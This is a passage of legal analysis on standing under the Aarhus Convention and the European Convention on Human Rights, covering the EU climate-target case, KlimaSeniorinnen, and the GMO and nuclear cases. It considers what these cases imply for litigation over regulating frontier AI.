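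The organisations won some points. The court held that the Commission had misread the regulation by treating one climate law as the only relevant environmental law. The Commission was also wrong to say that organisations could not criticise an impact assessment in a review request simply because it has no legal effects of its own. In future cases, organisations may rely on defects in preparatory documents when they challenge the final administrative act. Because the Commission's errors may have prompted the lawsuit, the court ordered the organisations to pay their own costs and only a third of the Commission's.

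But the court excluded this impact assessment from internal review for a different reason. It accepted that the Commission does not itself act in a legislative capacity when it prepares such documents, but held that this one amounted to legislative activity because the Commission had prepared it with a view to changing the law. That is hard to reconcile with the Compliance Committee's view, in its Slovak case, that a ministry preparing a bill remains a public authority until it submits the draft. Applied to AI, the court's approach would prevent organisations from using internal review to contest the risk assessment behind a new law, even if the assessment contained serious mistakes.

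The judgment may not be final. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Greenhouse gas emission allocations* (2026), the organisations may appeal on points of law within two months and ten days of notification. The deadline therefore cannot fall before 12 November 2026. GLAN's *EU Court rejects 2030 climate targets case on procedural grounds* (2026), published on the day of the judgment, does not announce an appeal.

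### Emergency measures adopted without Parliament

The climate targets were legislation by any definition, but ten months earlier the General Court had extended the exclusion to a measure that was not legislation under the EU treaties.

When Russian gas supplies fell in 2022, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted an emergency regulation to speed up permits for renewable energy. The regulation exempted some projects from environmental assessments. The Council adopted it under Article 122(1) of the treaty, a procedure that does not involve the European Parliament. The Swedish association Föreningen Svenskt Landskapsskydd and other environmental associations asked the Council for an internal review of the regulation. The Council refused, saying that the regulation counted as legislation under the Convention because of its content and effects.

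The associations argued that the Council's regulation was an administrative act because EU law defines legislative acts by the procedure used to adopt them, and the Council had not used a legislative procedure. The General Court of the European Union rejected this argument in *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025). The Aarhus Regulation excludes institutions acting in a "legislative capacity" but does not refer to the treaty's legislative procedures, so acting in that capacity need not mean using one of those procedures.

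The court took the same approach in a parallel case decided the same day, 12 November 2025. Richelle and Bertram (2026), in *Environmental Justice in Times of Emergency*, list three factors that favoured treating the measure as legislative: the Council had broad discretion over what to adopt, it acted in a special political context, and it did not need prior authorisation from another law. Most Commission rules do need such authorisation, so the ruling should leave them open to review.

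Richelle and Bertram object that the court listed features of one regulation without saying which of them make an act legislative. An institution that wants to avoid review can therefore argue that its act resembles that regulation, and organisations cannot easily predict whether the argument will succeed. They also question the democratic justification for excluding legislative acts from review, because the elected Parliament had no part in this regulation. The ministers in the Council answer to their own parliaments, but this is a weaker form of democratic control. Richelle and Bertram warn that the court may have created an "Aarhus-free zone" for emergency measures. If a national right of review contained the same exclusion, a government that regulated AI by emergency decree could make the Council's argument too.

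It is unclear whether the associations appealed before their own deadline, which fell in January 2026.

### Does any route to the targets remain?

The case for the limit rests on the separation of powers. The Parliament and the Council chose the climate targets after weighing them against other interests. If internal review covered those targets, Commission officials could set them aside at the request of one organisation, and the farmers and drivers who would bear the cost of stricter targets would have no comparable say. The General Court added that people must be able to foresee which rules apply to them, which would be difficult if the Commission could stop applying a law it considered inadequate.

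This is a good reason to keep the Commission from rewriting laws, but a weaker one for keeping the question from judges, because the EU courts can already annul legislation. Member states and EU institutions can ask them to do so without passing the Plaumann test, but the public cannot.

In *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU's Climate Ambition?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Christina Eckes and Maiju Mähönen accept that the Commission cannot rewrite legislation. But the EU courts have long justified their strict standing rules by saying that the treaties provide a complete system of remedies, and Eckes and Mähönen doubt that claim if no realistic route leads to a ruling on the EU's climate targets. The Plaumann test blocks direct actions, and internal review does not reach legislation. Eckes and Mähönen regard the remaining routes as uncertain.

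One remaining possibility is a plea of illegality under Article 277 of the treaty, which allows a party in a case before the EU courts to argue that a general act behind the contested decision is itself unlawful. GLAN and CAN Europe first denied that they were making such a plea, then told the judges at the hearing that they were making it implicitly. The General Court of the European Union found that the plea was in any case aimed at the wrong part of the Commission's decision. The court also noted that the organisations had never argued that its reading of the Aarhus Regulation breached their right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter. A future claimant could make both arguments more carefully, so it is too strong to say that no route exists, although nobody has yet shown that this one works.

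The other possibility is a preliminary reference from a national court, but climate claimants have met a further obstacle there. *Strategic Climate Litigation before National Courts* describes cases from 2023 and 2024 in which judges in Spain, the Czech Republic and Italy allowed governments, to varying degrees, to use EU law as a defence against claims that national climate policy was too weak. A Belgian appeal court rejected that defence. Where it succeeds, claimants can be left with no court willing to review the EU's target, because the national court defers to it and the EU courts will not hear a direct challenge.

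The same problem could arise with the next target. The EU's scientific advisers on climate recommended domestic cuts of 90 to 95% by 2040. The legislature adopted a headline target of 90% but allowed international credits to supply up to five percentage points of it, so domestic cuts could be as low as 85%. That gap raises a legal question as well as a political one. Several national courts, and the Strasbourg court in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, have reviewed whether national targets are lawful, but the EU courts have yet to do so for the EU's own targets.

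## What the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment took from the Convention and what it rejected

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women obtained a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights on whether climate legislation was adequate, which GLAN and CAN Europe could not obtain from the EU courts in Luxembourg. The court found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, in breach of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It discussed the Aarhus Convention at some length but declined to copy that convention's rule on standing.

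### Why the association could complain and its members could not

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz has more than 2,000 members, whose average age is 73. In November 2016 the association and four of its members asked the Swiss authorities to aim for domestic emissions at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 and at least 50% below them by 2030. They also asked for the measures needed to meet Switzerland's existing target of a 20% cut. The environment department refused, and two Swiss courts dismissed the appeals without examining whether climate policy was adequate.

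The four women told the Strasbourg court how heatwaves affected them. One, who wore a pacemaker, had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day. Another said that heat aggravated her asthma and lung disease. The court accepted that their quality of life had suffered but rejected all four complaints. To bring a climate case, an individual must be highly exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The women did not meet this threshold, which the court called "especially high", because they had not shown that they had a critical medical condition that precautions available in Switzerland could not relieve.

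The court set a strict standing test for individuals and a more open one for associations, to avoid two problems. Climate change affects everyone to some degree, so a generous test would let almost anyone ask judges to change climate policy, which would amount to an actio popularis. Under a very strict test, even obvious government failures could escape review.

The court could hear the association's complaint because its case law distinguishes being a victim from representing one. An association cannot suffer the health effects of a heatwave, so it cannot be a victim of one, but it can complain on behalf of people who might be. The court had similarly allowed an organisation in *Câmpeanu*, a Romanian case, to complain on behalf of a man who had died without authorising it to act.

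### Aarhus as evidence

The court began its reasoning on associations in paragraph 489 by citing *Gorraiz Lizarraga*, an earlier Spanish case in which it had said that associations are sometimes the only means citizens have of defending themselves against complex administrative decisions. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* it added that this is especially true of climate change, "a common concern of humankind", and that the people who will suffer most have little say in today's decisions.

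In paragraph 490, the court quoted the Aarhus Convention's preamble, which recognises everyone's right to live in an adequate environment and their duty to protect it, alone and with others. In paragraph 491, it discussed environmental organisations, citing Article 2(5) and the limits on what states may require of them. In paragraph 492, it cited EU case law interpreting Article 9(3) together with the Charter.

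The court then looked at national practice. A comparative study from 2019 had found broad standing, in law and in practice, in 13 of the 28 countries that were then EU members. Several countries had widened access, but the Netherlands had enacted restrictions and the United Kingdom was planning some. In the court's own survey of 38 states, summarised in paragraph 494, at least 34 let environmental associations that met certain criteria sue to protect the environment or people whom a specific hazard might affect. All but five of the Council of Europe's 46 members had ratified Aarhus.

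There was much less evidence on climate cases. Courts in five countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands) had considered whether associations could bring them. Seven states would probably not allow it, and most of the others had no conclusive case law.

None of this material bound the court, which can enforce only the human rights convention. But the court interprets that convention in harmony with other international law where it can, and it takes account of what European states have agreed to elsewhere. Aarhus and the survey showed that associations suing on behalf of others were already familiar in most of Europe, so the court could grant one standing without introducing something foreign to national law.

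The court's reasons for letting associations bring climate cases, given in paragraphs 497 to 499, do not depend on Aarhus. The court said that these cases are complex and expensive, and that their outcome affects many people. It added that the harm may be irreversible, and that some people will suffer it later if governments fail to act in time.

### Why the court did not copy the Aarhus rule

In paragraph 501, the court found it "pertinent to have regard" to the Aarhus Convention when designing its own test for standing, but then gave three reasons for caution.

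The Court first noted that Aarhus is meant to promote public participation in environmental matters, while the European Convention on Human Rights is meant to protect individuals. A birdwatching society can use Aarhus to challenge the unlawful draining of a marsh where nobody lives. In Strasbourg, it would have to explain whose human rights the draining had violated.

The court also contrasted climate change with the "more linear and localised" problems that it thought Aarhus was designed to address. When a factory poisons a river, the pollution has one source and the people harmed downstream can be identified. Greenhouse gases come from countless ordinary activities in every country and cause harm through a long chain of effects.

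This is the least convincing of the three reasons. Aarhus also covers nuclear power stations, which can concern people in several countries. The contrast also seems to support the opposite conclusion, because a rule that lets organisations sue without showing a distinctive injury is needed more when the harm is so widespread that nobody can show one.

Finally, the court noted that Aarhus assumes that qualifying organisations are affected, whereas the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow an actio popularis, a claim brought in the public interest by someone who is not personally affected. This reason is stronger because it rests on the victim requirement in Article 34, which the court has to apply.

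### The court's own test

Paragraph 502 sets three conditions for an association that complains about inadequate climate action. It must be lawfully established in the country concerned or have standing to act there. Its statutes must dedicate it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in the country, which may include defending those rights against climate change. It must also be genuinely qualified and representative to act for people whose lives, health or well-being are subject to specific threats or adverse effects of climate change.

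The court also considers whether the association is non-profit, what it does, who its members are, how openly it governs itself, and whether granting it standing would serve the proper administration of justice.

| | Organisation using Aarhus | Association in a Strasbourg climate case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Must meet the requirements of national law, within limits | Must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there |
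| Purpose | Promoting environmental protection | Defending the human rights of members or other affected people |
| Representing people | Not required by Aarhus itself | Must be genuinely qualified and representative |
| Effect on someone | Deemed to have an interest under Article 9(2); national criteria apply under Article 9(3) | Must act for people facing specific threats or effects, though they need not qualify as victims |
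| Breach alleged | Of the rules on permits or of national environmental law | Of a human right |
| Failure to legislate | Not covered | Covered, if a positive obligation required legislation |

The first two conditions resemble those in Aarhus, but the requirement to represent affected people has no counterpart there. That requirement suits an association whose members are all elderly and vulnerable to heat. A foundation of climate scientists with no members might struggle to meet it despite knowing far more about emissions, although the words "other affected individuals" may allow the foundation to represent people who are not members.

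The Strasbourg court goes further than Aarhus on legislation. It found critical gaps in Switzerland's regulatory framework, including the lack of any carbon budget or other quantified national limit on emissions. But a Strasbourg applicant has to show that the gaps engage a human right, while a breach of an ordinary environmental statute is enough under Aarhus.

The court applied the test to the Swiss association in only a few paragraphs, relying on its statutes, membership and representativeness. It had no Swiss findings on the association's standing, because the national courts had never assessed it. The court also counted in the association's favour that its individual members lacked access to a court.

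### Did Aarhus influence the result?

ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation that intervened in the case, concludes that the court "heavily relied" on Aarhus and notes that the judgment mentions it 52 times. The count is weak evidence of that reliance, because the judgment quotes treaties, EU case law and national practice at length before the court's own analysis, and some of the mentions explain why the court would not follow Aarhus.

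Peters (2026), in *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, reads paragraph 501 almost the opposite way, as declaring that Aarhus does not apply in climate cases. She considers that declaration questionable for three reasons. Climate change consists of human-induced changes to the atmosphere, so it is an environmental matter. The court did not need to exclude Aarhus, because the case concerned legislative decisions, which Aarhus does not cover. Many other climate decisions, such as plans, programmes and regulations, are executive, and Aarhus can apply to them.

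Aarhus helped the court justify giving associations standing, but had less effect on the conditions they must meet. The court found Aarhus pertinent when designing its test, so it did not think it irrelevant. But it also added a requirement that many Aarhus organisations might fail, which it would not have done if it had relied heavily on Aarhus.

Peters's criticism is stronger against paragraph 494, where the court remarked in passing that Aarhus does not cover climate litigation. This is hard to defend as a general statement. Article 2(3) of Aarhus lists air and the atmosphere among the elements of the environment. In the GLAN case, the EU's General Court treated climate legislation as environmental law, and the subject of climate change did not bar internal review.

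Switzerland is a party to Aarhus, and the Swiss case included a claim of the kind that Article 9(3) covers, because the association had asked the authorities to carry out measures required by existing climate law. That claim also slightly weakens Peters's second objection, since it means the case was not wholly about legislation. The court's remark is accurate only if it means that Aarhus gives no right to challenge a parliament's climate targets.

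### The right to a hearing in a national court

The Strasbourg court also held that Switzerland had denied the association its right, under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, to have a court decide genuine disputes about civil rights.

The European Court of Human Rights found that most of the association's requests fell outside Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They sought new targets or legislation, and Article 6 gives nobody a right to have a court compel parliament to pass a law. The association also asked the authorities to carry out measures under existing law. The court linked this request to the right to life in the Swiss constitution, which also protects physical integrity, and held that the association was defending its members' rights.

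Under Article 6, the outcome of the case must also be "directly decisive" for the right in question. Applicants in earlier disputes over nuclear power stations had failed because they could not show a serious, specific and imminent danger. The European Court of Human Rights relaxed the imminence requirement for climate change. If future harm is real and highly probable unless the authorities act, a national court should not turn the case away only because the harm is not strictly imminent.

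Although Swiss judges were entitled to protect the separation of powers, the Strasbourg court found that they had impaired the very essence of the right of access to a court. They had not examined the association's standing, and they had assumed, without looking properly at the science, that there was still time to prevent dangerous warming.

Aarhus has arguably had more influence on Article 6 than on victim status. A strict reading of Article 6 would exclude an association that defends only the public interest, because no civil right of its own is at stake. The court had moved away from that reading in earlier environmental cases, partly by relying on Aarhus principles. It also said in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that rights to environmental information and participation may count as civil rights if national law grants them. By analogy, if a statute gave organisations a right to see safety reports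 on AI models, a state that barred them from enforcing it in court might breach Article 6, and they could argue this without anyone having to prove that AI threatens their life.

### Judge Eicke's dissent

Judge Tim Eicke wrote the judgment's only separate opinion. He agreed that there was a breach of Article 6, although he would have found one for the individual women. He rejected the rest, including the new rule on associations.

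His first argument is textual. Article 34 allows an organisation to apply if it claims to be a victim, and the Swiss association was not a victim. Associations could represent victims, as lawyers already do, but the majority had given them standing in their own right, whether or not their members were victims.

He accepted that the court might make an exception if no individual could ever qualify, since important rights would otherwise go unprotected. But the majority had found only that these four women lacked sufficient evidence, so a sicker applicant with better medical records might still succeed. On that view, the association was not needed to protect these rights, and the court should have waited for a stronger individual case.

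Eicke also argued that the majority had created the actio popularis it claimed to be avoiding. The Court accepted that climate change may affect everyone, and it allowed an association to act for any affected person in the country, even one who is not a member or does not meet the test for victims. Together, these rules in effect let an association sue on behalf of the population.

His last concern was practical. Applicants normally have to try the national courts first. If national law denies associations standing, they may reach Strasbourg without any judge having examined the evidence, and the Strasbourg court would have to assess hundreds of pages of emissions data itself. Alternatively, states might feel obliged to change their own rules on standing. He also doubted that litigation would speed up climate action, because governments have often changed the law by the time the court rules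 on it. The Swiss women waited more than seven years from their first request to the judgment. A similar delay would matter more for AI, because models have changed far more in seven years than sources of emissions such as heating systems have.

The majority gave partial answers in the judgment. On the text, it relied on its earlier decisions that an association might have standing without being a victim. On the actio popularis, it pointed to the conditions in paragraph 502, especially the link with people who face specific threats. Peters explains the result by arguing that the court had restricted individual standing so severely that associations were one of the few routes left. This is a fair description of how the test works in practice, and it also responds to Eicke's argument about necessity. It does not fully meet his point, however, because the majority itself had set the threshold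 for individuals.

*Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) similarly contrasts the high threshold for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for the association. If those criteria are only formal, Eicke is close to being right about the actio popularis. Whether he is right therefore depends largely on how strictly the court checks that an association is representative.

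### An Austrian organisation recognised under national law

The court had a chance to show this in *Fliegenschnee v. Austria*, decided on 18 November 2025. Three individuals and an environmental organisation had asked the Austrian authorities to issue an ordinance under the Trade Act banning the sale of fossil fuels or taking equally effective measures. The organisation, which Austria recognised under its environmental impact assessment law, relied on Article 9(3) of Aarhus for standing and said it represented the general public.

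The court declared the application inadmissible. It accepted that the organisation was lawfully established and existed to protect the environment, but questioned, without elaborating, whether it could defend its members' human rights. Peters infers that recognition of the kind Aarhus requires is not enough for standing in Strasbourg. The court added that states must have an adequate regulatory framework on climate change but can choose their own measures, so the human rights convention did not oblige Austria to adopt this particular ban.

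The organisation would probably have lost under the older case law as well. Peters notes that it did not claim that Austria had violated the organisation's own human rights, and that it had been able to take its case as far as the Constitutional Court. She is troubled that the court applied the *KlimaSeniorinnen* test to an executive measure. She had thought the test could be confined to failures to legislate, with the older rules still governing administrative decisions. Under those rules an organisation can complain that a state has denied it information or access to a court, and she argues that this should remain possible in climate cases.

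After KlimaSeniorinnen, an organisation working on AI would still need to show in Strasbourg that it represents people whose rights are at risk, even if recognition under a future AI statute got it into a national court. It would also do better to complain that a country has no workable system for controlling dangerous models than to demand a specific measure, such as a ban on training models above a certain size.

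### Which of the court's reasons apply to AI

The court created standing for associations "in this specific context", meaning climate change. Anyone who wanted to use it to challenge a failure to regulate frontier AI would have to persuade the court to extend it, and some of the court's reasons for it apply less well to AI than others.

Of the court's reasons for giving associations standing, the complexity of the cases applies best to frontier AI. A case about how a government should have tested a model would need expensive experts, and few individuals could pay for them. The court first made its remark about associations and complex administrative decisions in a case that was not about climate.

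Irreversibility also has an obvious parallel in AI, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall every copy. But the court also relied on evidence of irreversibility, from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened disputed those reports, so the court could take it as fact that climate change seriously threatens human rights, that states know this and can act, and that current efforts are insufficient.

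Experts disagree much more about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the court ordinarily requires convincing evidence that a future violation is likely, dismissing "mere suspicion or conjecture". An association that complained about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, for example, and could show that some had already happened would have a better chance than one claiming that a future model might escape human control, even if loss of control would be far worse.

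The argument about future people applies only partly to AI. The court said that states owe their duties under the human rights convention to people alive now, but that future generations cannot take part in present decisions and short-term interests may therefore prevail. That reasoning could apply to any lasting harm, but in the climate case states had promised in the UN climate treaty to protect the climate for future generations. The timing also differs, because the worst effects of emissions fall on people who are now children or not yet born, while an AI disaster within the next few years would mostly harm people who can already vote.

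The phrase "common concern of humankind" comes from the same climate treaty. Risks from AI may be just as widely shared, but a claimant who applied the phrase to them would be describing a fact and could not rely on the treaty to give it legal weight.

The largest gap is the lack of agreed targets for AI risk. The court gave Switzerland little latitude over the aim of its climate policy, partly because states had committed to carbon neutrality, but much more over the means. Judges could compare Swiss law with goals that governments had endorsed. If an association argued that a country's AI rules left a 1% chance of a disaster killing thousands of people, judges would have no agreed maximum to apply. They would have to decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable, and they try to leave that sort of policy choice to parliaments. They would find it easier to rule against a country that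 had no AI rules at all.

In one respect, frontier AI is more like the factory pollution in the court's older cases than like climate change, because a small number of identifiable companies develop it and a government can regulate them directly. The court has long held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing, operation, security and supervision, and that this duty covers private industry and risks that have not yet caused harm. An AI claimant could rely on that case law without any climate treaty.

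Standing would again be difficult to establish, because the victims of AI are dispersed like those of climate change. *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, a 2025 judgment on large-scale pollution, shows what the older approach can offer. According to ClientEarth, the applicants only had to prove that they lived in areas the authorities had designated as polluted, not that pollution had reached them individually and made them ill. The court found a violation of the right to life. No authority can designate such areas for a cyberattack that might hit any hospital in the country. The court apparently did not extend association standing to this case, which would be consistent with the court having created it only for climate change. If so, an AI association could fit neither line of case law, because the source of risk resembles a factory but the victims live everywhere.

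A government might also argue that it can do nothing because the leading developers are abroad. Switzerland made a similar argument about its small share of global emissions, and the court rejected it. Each state is responsible for what it can do within its own jurisdiction, and a claimant does not have to prove that the harm would not have occurred if the state had acted, only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing it. This causation rule comes from ordinary human rights cases, so it should apply to AI. For a country without a frontier developer, reasonable measures might include safety conditions on the models that hospitals and power companies may use.

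Most of the court's objections to the Aarhus rule would not bind states creating a new right. Strasbourg sets a minimum, and states may protect people more generously in their own law or in other treaties. A parliament could therefore follow Aarhus's approach to environmental law and let recognised organisations challenge breaches of AI law without requiring them to represent particular people. The bar on an actio popularis would matter only if such an organisation lost in the national courts and took its case to Strasbourg.

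## How the right has worked for modified crops, nuclear plants and car software

Organisations have also used the Aarhus Convention, or EU law that applies it, against genetically modified crops, nuclear reactors and the software in diesel cars. These technologies resemble frontier AI more closely than climate change does, because a few companies design them and an authority has to approve them, whereas the emissions in *KlimaSeniorinnen* came from countless sources. Claimants tended to win when they argued that an authority had excluded people or misread the law, and to lose when they argued that its experts had misjudged a risk.

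### Modified crops and an amendment that took twenty years

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a living thing whose genes have been altered with laboratory techniques. When governments negotiated the Convention in the 1990s, companies had only just begun to sell modified crops. Critics feared that the plants would pass their genes to wild relatives or cause allergies, and the industry replied that nobody had found such harm. The negotiators therefore faced a new technology, disputed risks and large commercial interests, much as they would with AI today.

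The Aarhus Convention, as adopted in 1998, gave the public weaker rights over a field of modified maize than over an oil refinery. It required each party to apply the rules on participation to releases of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) "to the extent feasible and appropriate", within its national law. Inf'OGM, a French information service on GMOs, reads this as no obligation to set up a procedure. Reluctant states also had a reason to wait, because governments were still negotiating a separate treaty on modified organisms, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which they adopted in January 2000.

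The parties agreed on a firmer rule in Almaty, Kazakhstan, on 27 May 2005. The text, printed in the UK government's *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2008), adds an Article 6 bis and an annex. Before an authority decides whether to allow the release or sale of a GMO, it must inform the public early and let people submit any comments they consider relevant. It must then publish its decision and reasons. States may skip the procedure in a few cases, such as when they have already approved the same GMO for sale.

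The annex also lists information that an authority may never treat as confidential, including a general description of the organism, its intended uses, the plans for monitoring it and responding to an emergency, and the environmental risk assessment. A company can therefore protect some trade secrets but cannot keep confidential the assessment that explains why it considers the product safe. A similar list for AI could cover a developer's risk assessment of a model without requiring publication of the model's weights.

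The amendment is weaker on access to courts, which it does not mention. It also takes GMO decisions out of Article 6, and Article 9(2) guarantees a right to challenge only Article 6 decisions. An organisation excluded from a GMO consultation therefore could not count on the automatic standing it would have in a case about a refinery. Unless national law extended Article 9(2) to GMO decisions, the organisation would have to use Article 9(3) and meet any criteria the state had set.

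The amendment needed ratification by three quarters of the states and organisations that were parties to the Convention in 2005. Ukraine's ratification on 20 January 2025 met that threshold, and the amendment entered into force for 33 parties on 20 April 2025, almost twenty years after its adoption. Croatia became the 34th on 8 September 2026, going by the dates in the Dutch government's *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*. More than a dozen parties to the Convention have not joined the amendment, including Greece and Kazakhstan, even though Kazakhstan hosted the meeting in Almaty.

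Schomaker (2025), in *Statement on Entry into force of the GMO Amendment*, expects the amendment to give the Cartagena Protocol a "major boost". Schomaker heads the secretariat of the UN's biodiversity convention, which oversees the protocol. The effect inside the EU will probably be smaller, because EU law already required governments to consult the public before a GMO release. The amendment took twenty years to enter into force, and an AI treaty that leaves its hardest part for a later amendment could face a similar delay.

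### How much doubt an organisation must raise

Organisations in the EU did not have to wait for the amendment. The Commission authorises modified food and feed after a scientific assessment by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and an organisation can then request an internal review of the authorisation.

The leading case is about an insect-resistant, weedkiller-tolerant soybean that Monsanto produced by crossing two modified parents. The company wanted to import it into Europe, not grow it there. EFSA concluded that it was as safe as an ordinary soybean, and the Commission authorised it on 28 June 2012. That August, TestBioTech, a German association that promotes independent research on biotechnology, and two other German organisations asked the Commission to review the authorisation. They argued that EFSA had wrongly treated the soybean as substantially equivalent to an ordinary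 one, neglected the combined effects of the parents' modifications, and failed to examine the risks to the immune system properly. They also objected that nobody had required monitoring of health effects once the soybean was on sale. The Commission rejected every argument in January 2013, and the organisations sued.

The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2016) dismissed TestBioTech's case but settled several points in favour of future claimants. The Commission had wanted TestBioTech to prove that the authorisation broke the GMO regulation, but the judges required only evidence substantial enough to raise "serious doubts" about its lawfulness. They acknowledged that organisations can usually see only public information, so once an organisation has raised serious doubts, the Commission must examine all the relevant information itself and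 cannot simply arbitrate between the organisation and the company. Monsanto had argued that judges should correct only mistakes so glaring that a non-scientist could spot them. The court refused to review the authorisation less strictly than in any other challenge to a GMO authorisation, because the Convention aims at wide access to justice.

TestBioTech still lost, mainly because it faced a higher standard in court than in its request to the Commission. An organisation can get the Commission to reconsider a decision by raising serious doubts, but judges will annul the Commission's answer on a complex scientific question only if the organisation produces evidence that makes the Commission's factual assessment implausible.

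One of TestBioTech's arguments shows how hard this is. The modified soybean differed from its ordinary counterpart in its levels of daidzein and genistein, two compounds found naturally in soya. The Commission replied that the levels were within the range found in the reference plants. According to the court, TestBioTech never explained what was manifestly wrong with that reply. It might have done better if it could have shown, for instance, that the reference plants had grown in conditions so unusual that the range was meaningless. TestBioTech had also attached tables of scientific literature to its application, but the judges would not search them for arguments it had not made in the main text.

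Its argument based on EFSA's own guidance on assessing GMOs also failed, because the court held that the guidance did not bind the Commission. An organisation that accused an AI regulator of ignoring its scientific advisers' testing guidelines might fail for the same reason, unless the law made the guidelines binding.

The appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union also failed. In *TestBioTech and Others v Commission* (2019), the judges confirmed the test of serious doubts and held that an organisation cannot bring grounds or evidence to court that it left out of its request for review. At the time, an organisation had six weeks to write that request. Even with today's slightly longer deadline, it must gather nearly all its scientific evidence before it knows how the Commission will reply.

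The organisations had complained that the General Court accepted the test of serious doubts in principle but in practice demanded proof that the soybean was unsafe. The Court of Justice answered that the paragraphs they cited did not show this. ClientEarth thinks the court "ducked this important question" by reading the arguments formalistically. The criticism is fair, because the difference between raising a doubt and showing a manifest error decided most of the case, and the court did little to explain how an outsider with only public data could show such an error.

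Winning would not have taken the soybean off the market either. The General Court pointed out that the Commission chooses what to do after a review, so an organisation cannot demand a particular measure. The dispute took more than seven years from the authorisation to the final judgment, and an AI developer would have replaced a model several times in that period.

TestBioTech did win one case. In 2015 the Commission authorised three other modified soybeans, then refused to review most of TestBioTech's complaints, saying they were about health, not the environment. The General Court of the European Union disagreed, and its *The General Court annuls the decision whereby the Commission rejected an application* (2018) explains why. Someone has to grow a modified plant before anyone can eat it, and the plant is part of the environment while it grows. Rules on the health risks of GMOs therefore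 count as environmental law, even for plants grown outside the EU. The Commission had to consider the complaints again.

That victory let organisations raise a wider range of arguments but did not make the scientific ones easier to win. On 18 October 2023 the court rejected two more lawsuits, over imports of modified soybeans and maize, because the association had not proved that the Commission made any legal error, according to Testbiotech's *General Court of the European Union rejects lawsuits against approvals* (2023).

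The 2018 reasoning about soybeans would not apply to most AI risks. Soybeans have some link to the environment because they grow in fields, but a model that helps a criminal break into a bank has no comparable link. An organisation could not bring a case about such a model under the existing Convention and would need a separate right to do so.

### Nuclear plants: who takes part, and when

A reactor accident is unlikely but could harm people hundreds of kilometres away, so it is hard to decide whom an authority must consult.

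EDF, the French state-owned power company, is building two reactors at Hinkley Point C in south-west England. The UK government had concluded that significant effects abroad were unlikely, so it did not invite the German public to comment. Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green politician in Germany, complained to the Compliance Committee in 2013. In her case (ACCC/C/2013/91 in the collection by Schneider and Andrusevych), the committee found that even a small risk of a very serious event can make people "concerned". On 19 June 2017 it held that the United Kingdom had breached Article 6(2) by not giving the German public a reasonable chance to learn about the project and take part.

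Ireland is much closer to Hinkley Point than Germany is, but its government told the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament, that it was not a party to the case. One person in Germany was able to take a question to the committee that the Irish government had not.

The finding changed the procedure but not the project. In July 2017 the UK's business and energy department (BEIS) proposed further engagement with Germany in *Espoo Implemenation Committee Recommendations*, a letter about the Espoo Convention, which is a separate treaty on environmental assessment across borders. Kotting-Uhl wanted EDF to stop building until the consultation was over. But construction had started in 2016, and a Guardian report reposted in the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention over Hinkley Point* called it very unlikely that the finding would affect the reactors.

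In another case about Hinkley Point, two Austrian organisations, GLOBAL 2000 and OEKOBUERO, objected that they had no way to challenge the European Commission's approval of British state aid for the plant. In 2021 the committee found that the EU had failed to comply with Articles 9(3) and 9(4). The Convention can therefore cover a decision to subsidise a dangerous technology, even if that decision sets no safety conditions.

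The committee has been strict about consultations that come too late. Slovakia consulted the public on reactors at Mochovce only after it had permitted their construction. The committee reasoned that once a plant is built, political and commercial pressure makes it unrealistic to refuse an operating permit, even if the authority still has the legal power to do so. The Dutch government also consulted too late over a plant at Borssele. In 2006 it agreed that the plant would close in 2033, and it later consulted the public on a licence amendment that it could refuse only on nuclear safety grounds. The Convention requires consultation while all options are open, and the committee found that they no longer were.

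The committee was more lenient with the Czech Republic, which began assessing new reactors before anyone had chosen their design. It accepted this "black box" approach as long as people, including those in Germany, could take part later, when the exact design and its risks were being considered.

These findings suggest that an authority could consult the public twice about an AI model: before training, on the plan and its safeguards, and again when the test results are in. The second consultation would be needed because a developer cannot know everything a model will be able to do before training it. If the authority held its first consultation after the developer had spent heavily on training, it would come under the same pressure as at Mochovce.

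### Doel and the unlawful extension that stayed in force

In the Belgian case, the decision was a statute. Belgian law required two old reactors at Doel, near Antwerp, to stop producing electricity in 2015. That June, parliament allowed them to run for ten more years, and the operator was to carry out major upgrades. Two environmental federations, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the act, arguing that parliament had passed it without an environmental assessment or public participation.

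The Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2019 (case C-411/17) that the extension and the upgrades were one project, and that Belgium should have assessed its effects before parliament passed the act. The EU directive on environmental impact assessment exempts projects that a legislature approves in detail, but only if the legislative process achieves the directive's aims, such as informing the public. The ruling applied the directive, not the Convention, but it fits the Compliance Committee's view that a parliament acts as a public authority when it authorises a particular project.

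The organisations won their case, but both reactors ran until 2025, as parliament had originally planned. The Court of Justice allowed Belgium's Constitutional Court to leave the act in force temporarily if annulling it would seriously threaten the electricity supply and the government had no other way to prevent this. In March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the act but preserved its effects until the end of 2022 at the latest, so that the authorities could carry out the missing assessment.

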